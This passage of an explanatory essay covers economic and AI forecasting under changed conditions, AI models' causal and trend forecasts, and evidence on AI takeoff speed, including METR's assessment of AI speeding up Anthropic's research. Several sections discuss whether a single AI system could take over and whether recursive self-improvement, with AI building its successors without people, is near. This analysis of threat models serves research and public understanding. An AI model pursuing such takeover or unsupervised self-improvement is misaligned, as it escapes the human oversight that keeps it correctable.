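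Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that this would work only until people came to expect the inflation. When prices rise faster than workers expected, labour becomes cheap for firms, and they hire more people. Once workers expect the higher inflation, they ask for higher pay and firms lose the reason to hire. A simple version of their argument is

inflation = expected inflation + (5 − unemployment),

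with everything in percentage points. While people expect 2% inflation, the records show a neat trade-off, with 2% inflation at 5% unemployment and 4% inflation at 3% unemployment. Now suppose a government holds unemployment at 3%, and people expect each year's inflation to equal the last. Inflation is 4% in the first year, 6% in the second and 8% in the third. If the government then lets unemployment return to 5%, inflation stays at 8%, although the old records put it at 2%.

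By 1975 the United States had 8.5% unemployment and 9.1% inflation, a combination that the pattern of the 1960s had seemed to rule out. A jump in oil prices was partly responsible, so the episode isn't a clean test of the argument about expectations.

Robert Lucas generalised the point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). People base their behaviour partly on what they expect the government to do, so a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another. He proposed modelling what stays the same when policy changes, mainly people's preferences and the constraints they face, and working out their new behaviour from that.

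Suppose a household likes to keep its spending steady and plans 20 years ahead. Ignoring interest, it will spend a single payment of $1,000 at a rate of $50 a year. If the government promises $1,000 every year, the household can spend the full $1,000 each year. An economist who has seen only single payments would estimate that each dollar raises this year's spending by five cents. For the permanent payment, that estimate is 20 times too low. An economist who knows the household's preference and budget can work out both answers. Doing so requires a causal model of how people decide, but not a separate model of each person. Central banks' structural (DSGE) models grew out of this approach.

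But structural models have often forecast no better than much simpler ones. In the comparison on Austrian data, a structural model forecast GDP about as well as an equation that used only GDP's last value. In 2010 Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak tested a leading structural model on American data. It forecast inflation and growth about as well as the Federal Reserve's staff and a statistical model, but all three forecast very poorly.

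Edge and Gürkaynak also explained why such tests may be unfair. If a central bank responds well to every inflationary pressure it can foresee, the only changes in inflation left in the data will be surprises. Similarly, if a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C all winter, someone looking at the records would find no relation between the heater and the temperature. Forecasting contests held under a steady policy therefore reveal little about which model would predict the effects of a new policy.

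Stability across policies is a more relevant test, and structural models haven't clearly passed it. In 2003 Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested several models of monetary policy for shifts in their parameters. Some models with forward-looking households and firms were less stable than models based only on past values. Lucas was right that old relations can fail, but a modeller may specify preferences incorrectly, and then the parameters that were supposed to stay fixed change too.

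### What an agent needs to cope with any change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines whether an agent could handle such changes without causal knowledge. Its theorem covers forecasting, unlike the later theorem about agents with many goals. It assumes that the agent sees some facts about its environment, makes one decision and gets a score that depends on the decision and the outcome. It also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, as with a forecast that nobody acts on.

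The agent must also cope with a very large set of shifts. A shift may fix any variable in the environment at some value, move it by a constant amount, or change it by any other rule that doesn't depend on the rest of the environment. It may also be a random choice between several such changes. The agent knows which shift has happened but can't practise under the new conditions.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent always makes the best possible decision, one can recover the complete causal structure behind its score from its decisions. That structure includes every variable that influences the score, which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced environments in which some influence happens to make no difference to the best decision.

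Their proof looks for the point at which a decision changes, and the pump can show how this works. Suppose the agent scores one point for correctly predicting whether the pump will stop. The inspector holds the lamp on, and with probability p he also switches the pump off by hand. If q is P(pump stops | do(lamp on)), the pump stops with probability

p + (1 − p)q.

A perfect agent starts to predict "stop" when this exceeds one half. If it changes its answer at p = 2/7, an outsider can work out that q = 0.3, and therefore that the lamp doesn't control the pump. With the relay, the agent would predict "stop" even at p = 0.

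An outsider learns less from an imperfect agent. If the agent's success rate can fall up to ten percentage points short of the best possible, it might switch anywhere between p = 0.21 and p = 0.36, and the outsider's estimate of q could be anything from 0.22 to 0.36. Richens and Everitt prove that for agents close to the optimum, the possible error in the outsider's estimates grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may go undetected. They also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model lets an agent decide well under all these shifts.

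Few real forecasters face such a wide set of shifts. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller set would still have a causal model, but a less complete one. If the factory only tests its lamp, the forecaster needs to know that a lamp test doesn't stop the pump, but not what would happen if someone cooled the motor. If nobody interferes, the correlation is enough. She also doesn't need a causal model if she has time to collect new data after each change, since she would stop trusting the lamp after a few tests.

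The agent may not know which shift has happened, though. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) presents a framework that tracks probabilities for both the state of the environment and the shift. In the factory, the agent would estimate how likely it is that the lamp is on because of the heat, and how likely it is that an inspector is holding the button.

These models can use macro variables. A central bank may need to know how interest rates affect expected inflation and how expected inflation affects wages, but not what individual workers do. Its decisions also change the economy it is forecasting. The 2024 theorem excludes such cases, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.

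### Conditional questions for AI forecasters

The question "If the Democrats win the next election, will the economy shrink?" can call for a conditional forecast, which estimates how often the economy shrinks in the futures where they win, or a causal forecast, which estimates what difference their winning makes. Astral Codex Ten points out that a bad economy under a Republican president could help the Democrats win and then continue into the following year, so the conditional probability might be high even if their policies did no harm.

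The gap can be enormous. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a law to pause the training of the most advanced AI systems, and about the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages. The model gave the disaster a 62% chance if the law passed and 8% if it didn't. Its explanation was that Congress would pass such a law only after a severe shock, which would also make large damages likely. It gave the law a 1.5% chance, so its overall probability of a disaster was

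0.015 × 62% + 0.985 × 8% = 8.8%.

If a pause had no effect of its own, imposing one without a shock would leave the chance of a disaster at 8.8%. A policymaker who read the 62% as the effect of the law would make the same mistake as a manager who blames the lamp for the breakdowns.

In FutureSearch's commercial alternative, the forecaster imagines advising a particular person who is about to make a hard-to-reverse decision. This makes it less natural to reason backwards from the decision to its cause. The company says the results seem as good as a skilled human adviser's but offers no test of that claim, and it acknowledges that the method doesn't fix the problem in the pause example.

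AI systems have struggled even with ordinary conditional forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on simple ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the task. The institute's researchers think AI systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but expect gradual improvement.

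The institute's benchmark had included a related task from the start. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) paired questions and asked models for the probability of each combination of answers. Suppose a forecaster gives a recession a 20% chance and a record high in the stock market a 60% chance. If she treats them as independent, she gives the two together a 12% chance. If she thinks a record is only 20% likely in a recession, she should give 4%. These pairs test whether a forecaster knows which events tend to occur together, but not whether she knows if one causes the other. The human forecasters didn't answer the pairs, so the results can't show how people compare with models on this task.

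### Replaying a game with one change

Nobody can rerun an election with a different winner, so causal forecasts are hard to score. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. They stop a game between computer players at turn 60, give the forecaster a report on every civilisation, and then ask about the game 30 to 210 turns later, such as whether one civilisation will have more than 25 cities. To test causal forecasts, they copy the saved game, make one change and continue playing.

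The two changes tried so far are switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. The nine models tested included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, each model forecast the altered game more accurately when it was given information about the change, with gains of between 0.013 and 0.062 points. The models could therefore use some of the information, although predicting that an extra 500 gold will leave the treasury fuller later on requires little causal insight.

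A check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added an "if" clause that changed nothing. When the clause described the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, worse than answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the content of the change rather than to the word "if". That seems right, but the score also suggests that the model badly misjudged what the change would do.

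These pilots can't yet show how much worse models are at causal questions than at ordinary ones. For a three-way comparison, Lee and colleagues would also need questions about which events tend to occur together across many games, and they haven't released those. Ordinary forecasts in the game are also poor, with average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313 for the nine models. The computer players follow fixed rules, so the game leaves out the adaptation that worried Lucas.

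Researchers who test forecasters on real policies have to estimate what would have happened without those policies. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for five policy changes that affected Weibo Annotations, a fact-checking system run by users of the Chinese social network Weibo. A statistical model fitted to earlier data estimates how active the system would have been without each change. Human and AI forecasters then judge whether actual activity was at least 20% above that estimate, at least 20% below it, or in between. All 40 questions come from these five changes, and errors in the estimates can make the answer key wrong.

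Randomised experiments avoid that problem, and they provide the best evidence for AI systems. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was just as high for studies that were still unpublished when the model was trained. So a language model can predict some effects of interventions. But people in a typical survey experiment read a short text and answer questions straight away, so they have no time to adapt, and the model's training data includes a great deal about how people respond to texts.

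### Growth that suddenly stops

More capable language models can be worse at forecasting a change in conditions. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave about 27 models the first 60 steps of simulated epidemics as unlabelled numbers. Cases grew exponentially until a public health measure reduced transmission. The models made probabilistic forecasts up to 210 steps ahead, and those that scored higher on general tests tended to forecast worse (rank correlation −0.62). When the series grew linearly before a similar fall, the more capable models tended to forecast better (+0.61).

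The stronger models had detected the exponential growth and extended it further. Suppose 500 people are infected today and 2,000 will be infected at the later date. A model whose high estimate is 10,000 is wrong by 8,000, while one that extends the curve to a million is wrong by 998,000. Both models would correctly answer "yes" if asked only whether there will be more than 500 cases, so their answers would not show this difference. Merrill and colleagues found that on their Freeciv questions, more capable models did better on yes/no questions like this but worse on long-range forecasts of the values themselves.

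Real data gave similar results. The more capable models forecast measles in American states from 1928 to 1962 more accurately two weeks ahead but less accurately 20 weeks ahead. The measles result is strong evidence because Merrill and colleagues used every season with adequate data, whereas they had picked their examples from COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation because the trend in each had broken.

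The models had often learned that such trends end. When asked directly about the hyperinflations, they correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases, but recognising hyperinflation in the data did not make the more capable models more accurate than the less capable ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. For COVID-19, by contrast, naming the country and starting date was enough for the more capable models to become more accurate than the less capable ones again.

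### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI by expecting rapid growth to slow down. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including some questions on AI that could be checked within a few years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares some of their answers with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. The other three questions were about scores on standard tests of AI systems.

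| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly. This works well in most fields, but Astral Codex Ten suggests that in AI it may do worse than reasoning from one big idea, such as that models keep improving predictably as developers use more compute and data. Tetlock's earlier studies found that experts who relied on one big idea forecast worst.

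Alternatively, the four misses may really be one. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But faster AI progress makes all four more likely. If they were as closely linked as the forecasts allow, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Good forecasters who answer questions about many fields will occasionally have a surprise of that size. If this explanation is right, we should expect their later forecasts of AI to be too high about as often as too low.

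The same tournament gives some support to this reading, because the forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

But one miss in 2022 doesn't explain why forecasters kept making the same mistake after seeing the first surprises. Astral Codex Ten says they have underestimated AI every year. It reports that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of that year. These misses aren't independent either, because new forecasts can share an old assumption. A list of failures also leaves out the forecasts that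 were about right or too high. Even so, repeated errors in the same direction are more likely to come from a flawed method than from bad luck, and a forecaster who keeps guessing too low should raise her estimates.

It is less clear how she should do that. The institute's researchers told Astral Codex Ten that asking an AI forecaster to assume that progress will be fast doesn't help, because the forecaster then raises every AI-related estimate without working out what would follow. Extending the trend did well in the 2022 tournament, where even the forecasters' combined answers didn't beat it, but the same rule did terribly on the epidemics. To judge whether a trend will continue, a forecaster needs some idea of what keeps the growth going and what could stop it. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect or a government intervenes, and neither limit is visible in the early case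 counts.

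## What follows for the speed of AI progress

AI could help sustain its own progress if each generation of systems helps build a better one. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would then go from roughly human-level to far greater general capability. Hotz argues that because prediction is difficult, no system will suddenly overpower the rest unless it has a large majority of all compute.

A claim about prediction doesn't settle takeoff speed. Takeoff speed also depends on how much real-world results improve when predictions do, whether what a system learns in one field helps it in others, and how long it takes to find useful patterns with the data and feedback available.

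### What a better forecast is worth

Better prediction is useful only when it changes what someone does. Suppose a fruit grower can protect her trees from frost for $1,000 a night, and a frost costs her $10,000 if they are unprotected. Protecting them is worthwhile whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. If she knows only that frost comes on 20% of spring nights, she protects them every night.

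A forecast that separates nights with a 12% chance of frost from equally common nights with a 28% chance improves her expected Brier score from 0.160 to 0.154, but it saves her no money because she still protects the trees every night. A forecast that separates 5% nights from 35% nights improves the score to 0.138 and saves her an average of $250 a night, because she can leave the trees unprotected half the time. A perfect forecast would save her an average of $800 a night, which is the most that any level of intelligence could save her on this decision.

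The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that better information processing helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. A sophisticated model easily beats a simple one over short horizons, but in a chaotic world both eventually do no better than a rule of thumb. They therefore expect a company to gain much more from an AI engineer than from an AI chief executive. People can test an engineer's bridge design or program on its own merits, but they can't judge a ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has tried it.

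Barak and Edelman support this with average scores from the cognitive tests that Swedish men took for the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above it but earned three times as much. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. But these averages can't show how much a higher score would help a particular executive, or how useful an ability far beyond the human range would be.

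Kaj Sotala is more optimistic about what better prediction could achieve. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, he argues that a few extra variables can greatly improve a forecast. He suggests that the professor who forecast Poland's economy might have made his next model considerably more accurate by adding the government's caution. He also thinks superforecasters probably outperformed other forecasters without considering vastly more factors. Computer models already handle thousands of variables, far more than people can simulate in their heads. If a few more variables can help that much, modestly enlarging an AI's simulations and its stock of patterns could greatly increase what it can do.

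The Polish example shows that the right variable can help, but the professor learned which one it was only after he had turned out to be wrong. Adding variables without knowing which ones matter has a poor record. In the Fragile Families Challenge, thousands of extra variables improved predictions little beyond what the first four achieved. AI forecasters that can read hundreds of sources per question had only matched professionals by the summer of 2026. This is weak evidence for Barak and Edelman over Sotala, because the AI systems had been well behind a year earlier and may still be improving.

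Sotala also cites evidence that greater ability brings more success even among the most able people. A long-running American study followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people. Among those in the top 1% of ability, 7.5% of the highest quarter later earned patents and 3% got tenure at a leading American university, compared with 3.8% and 0.4% of the lowest quarter.

The Swedish and American figures are compatible, since extra ability can help a lot in research and less in leadership. Research matters more for takeoff speed, because building better AI is mostly research and engineering, the fields where Barak and Edelman expect AI to have its greatest advantage. They think hardware would still limit AI's progress, because a system can't get far by rewriting its own code if AI improves mainly through more computing power.

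Sotala also accepts that no AI could plan for every contingency, but he doesn't think it would need to. A strong chess player can't work out a winning strategy from the first move either, but wins by responding better as the game develops. Short-range advantages can also build up. If one company earns 1% more on its capital each month than a rival of the same size, and reinvests all its earnings, it will be 3.3 times as large after ten years, even if nobody in it plans more than a month ahead.

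Barak and Edelman answer that the rival would have AI engineers too. They compare AI systems that pursue long-term plans with people who use AI for short-term work, and doubt that those systems would have a decisive lead. This is an argument against one AI system taking over, but it doesn't settle how fast AI as a whole will improve, since everyone in their scenario has excellent AI engineers.

### Whether skill in one field carries over

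The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any single discovery could transform AI. In *Irreducible Detail*, he lists fields where good general theories leave most of the detail unpredictable. Natural selection explains why species suit their surroundings, but predicting the features of one species takes detailed knowledge of the others around it. There also seems to be no general way to break every code, so codebreakers have to learn many facts about particular codes and their weaknesses.

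Hanson thinks a brain or a program is clever mainly because it contains many powerful tools, each useful for some tasks but not all. Most of these tools take a lot of work to develop or improve. In his view, how they are organised matters somewhat, but usually less than having more and better ones. If he is right, there may be no powerful theory of intelligence to discover, and so no way for a project to gain an overwhelming lead by discovering it first.

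AI systems' scores on different tests tend to rise together, which at first seems to count against him. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

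However, scores can be correlated just because newer models are better at everything. Suppose that coding and mathematics are unrelated skills among models released at the same time, but that developers improve both every year. Let T be the variance in scores due to release date and W the variance among models of the same date, and suppose both are the same for the two skills. The correlation across all models is then

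T / (T + W).

If T is three times W, the correlation is 0.75, even though neither skill helps with the other. Epoch AI warns about this problem. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. The overall correlation is therefore only weak evidence that skills transfer.

Comparing models from the same period reduces the problem. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much of the variation in scores on four benchmarks a single weighted combination of those scores captured. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, it captured 92%. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun training models to reason step by step, it captured 64%.

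The drop fits Hanson's view that abilities can develop separately, but, as Krakauer acknowledges, four models are too few to confirm it. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the best combination of scores would capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. The newer models were also close to the maximum on some tests, which left little variation to compare.

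Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar pattern in a larger dataset. One general component captured about half of the variation in the scores behind Epoch's capability index. A weaker second component distinguished models that are good at operating computers but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and that work apparently didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics.

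The analyst offers two explanations for the general component. It may be "deep", meaning that one underlying ability improves performance on every task. Or it may be "contingent", meaning that the tasks need unrelated abilities, and developers improve them all because customers want models that can do everything. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for, although outsiders don't know what developers have put in their training data. If general capability predicted scores on such a benchmark, that would support the deep explanation.

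The contingent explanation is close to Hanson's, since developers have to pay for each improvement separately. This makes one project less likely to pull ahead through a single insight, but progress need not be slow. Developers have had enough money to improve many abilities at once, and AI systems that can do research would make each improvement cheaper.

### How long it takes to find a pattern

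Even if a few compressed regularities are enough to predict something, an AI won't necessarily find them quickly, because a pattern that is easy to use can still be hard to find. Physicists took centuries to discover quantum mechanics, yet, as Barak and Edelman point out, undergraduates now learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks.

The speed of AI progress depends partly on how often the learner gets feedback. If a new method makes the right choice 55% of the time and the old one 50%, it takes about 780 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would take less than a minute for a programmer who can run a thousand tests a minute, but more than 3,000 years for a campaign adviser who gets one result every four years.

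Sotala thinks an AI could avoid much of this delay by learning from existing records. Chess players improve by studying masters' games, guessing the next move and checking it. An AI could do the same with the many human conversations online, and it could make progress in mathematics and software without much contact with the outside world. He concedes that physics would probably require new experiments. Answering questions about the effects of a new policy may require them too.

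Long tasks create a further difficulty. If an AI gets feedback only at the end of a task, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, Barak and Edelman expect the useful feedback to shrink exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% chance of failure at each step, 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000. Checking intermediate results would help, but someone has to know what a good one looks like.

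Competition can also erase a pattern after someone has found it. Hanson argues that predicting the returns of particular assets would be so valuable that few people can often do it, and that gaining the ability must usually cost more than trading on it would earn. But a reader of his post pointed out that thermodynamics, another of his examples, sets a fixed limit on prediction, while participants in finance adapt to each new theory until the system is as unpredictable as before.

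This difference weakens Hotz's inference from markets to the rest of the world, because an alloy stays just as strong however many engineers know the recipe. A limit on predicting markets therefore need not limit science or engineering. But science has its own diminishing returns, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how large the returns would be if an AI used its intelligence to make itself smarter. He illustrates the question with a nuclear reactor, where each neutron leads to k new ones on average. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above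 1.

An AI that can improve by rewriting its software could grow much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories, even if each round of improvement brings the same return. The first nuclear reactor, built in 1942, illustrates why. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes because a few of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. With the same growth per generation but no delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,155 generations in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how long a generation lasts.

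Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", w units of work return only log(w) units. An AI that puts in 1,000 units gains 6.908. If it adds these to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gains 6.915, and further rounds hardly change the figure. In "intelligence combustion", a view he attributes to Hanson, many AI systems gradually speed up the growth of the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", a single system improves itself so quickly that it gets far ahead of everyone else.

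His main evidence for high returns is human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so a substantial gain in intelligence did not need exponentially more evolution. Human brains are also only about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains. People have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms.

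Yudkowsky calls his comparison of the intervals incredibly oversimplified. Barak and Edelman instead attribute human success to people being far better than chimpanzees at passing on knowledge. In their view, Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he could build on more of other people's work, not because he was cleverer. If so, much of the human advantage took thousands of years to accumulate. An AI could read most of what people have written, but it would still have to make new discoveries itself.

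The evolutionary evidence is fairly strong against the idea that every small gain in intelligence needs vastly more hardware. It is much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because what natural selection achieved with brains doesn't show how quickly human or AI engineers can improve AI.

### Trends without a natural scale

Measurements of AI progress could provide more direct evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this "time horizon" at 80% success grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, or about 11 or 12 doublings in six years.

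Epoch's capability index combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Among the models METR tested, every five points on the index corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The 20-point gap between those two models would therefore correspond to roughly a 16-fold increase in task length. A linear rise on the index can thus describe the same progress as exponential growth in task length.

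Epoch AI acknowledges that its scale is arbitrary. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. "Twice as fast" can therefore mean that the index gains twice as many points a year, even if no ability is improving at twice the rate.

The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In a progress report, METR (2026) called even this expanded set nearly saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). These trends are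 evidence against progress fizzling out early, but they don't show whether the cause is AI's own contribution or the money and people that companies keep adding.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed attempt to find out is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed Anthropic employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

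The estimate depends on the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

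Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is hard to tell by how much.

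Employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. As The Indian Express reports, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If AI makes the work it helps with 12 times faster (s = 12), an overall speed-up of 2 implies that it helps with about 55% of the work (f). Even infinitely fast AI on that share would raise the overall speed-up only to 2.2. A much larger speed-up would require AI to take over more kinds of work, as Hanson's picture of many separate tools would suggest. But the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, and it saw some signs that AI would soon make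 larger contributions on its own.

Naam compares the benchmark trends with data from real work. He reports that models at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the task length is about 16 minutes after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Time horizons projected from the capability index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR's task lengths assume a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast, which could explain much of the gap.

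If OpenAI's real-world figure stayed below the projections by a constant factor of 33, the gap would only be a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. But Naam finds that the real-world figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, so the gap is widening. This supports Barak and Edelman's view that success on well-defined tasks doesn't carry over fully to messier ones, but only weakly, because researchers may give better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

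The blogger Zvi reads METR's findings very differently in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Based on a simple extrapolation, he thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, could be less than a year away. He admits that the results from public models alone could reflect one jump and no lasting change in the rate of progress, but says the results from internal models rule that out. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It judges the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models to be low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

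After the rate of AI progress doubles, it could level off or grow explosively. Suppose the first round of help from AI raises the pace from 1 to 2, and each later round adds k times as much as the round before. If k is 0.5, the pace rises to 2.5, then 2.75, and never exceeds 3. If k is 1.2, it rises to 3.2, then 4.64, and keeps accelerating. METR's 1.9 is a single average rate since October 2025, so researchers can't use it to tell these cases apart. Epoch AI has a method for detecting accelerations, but it assumes one sudden change, and Epoch notes that real accelerations may be more continuous. To estimate k, researchers would need to know the rate of progress over several successive periods and how much of each increase came from AI.
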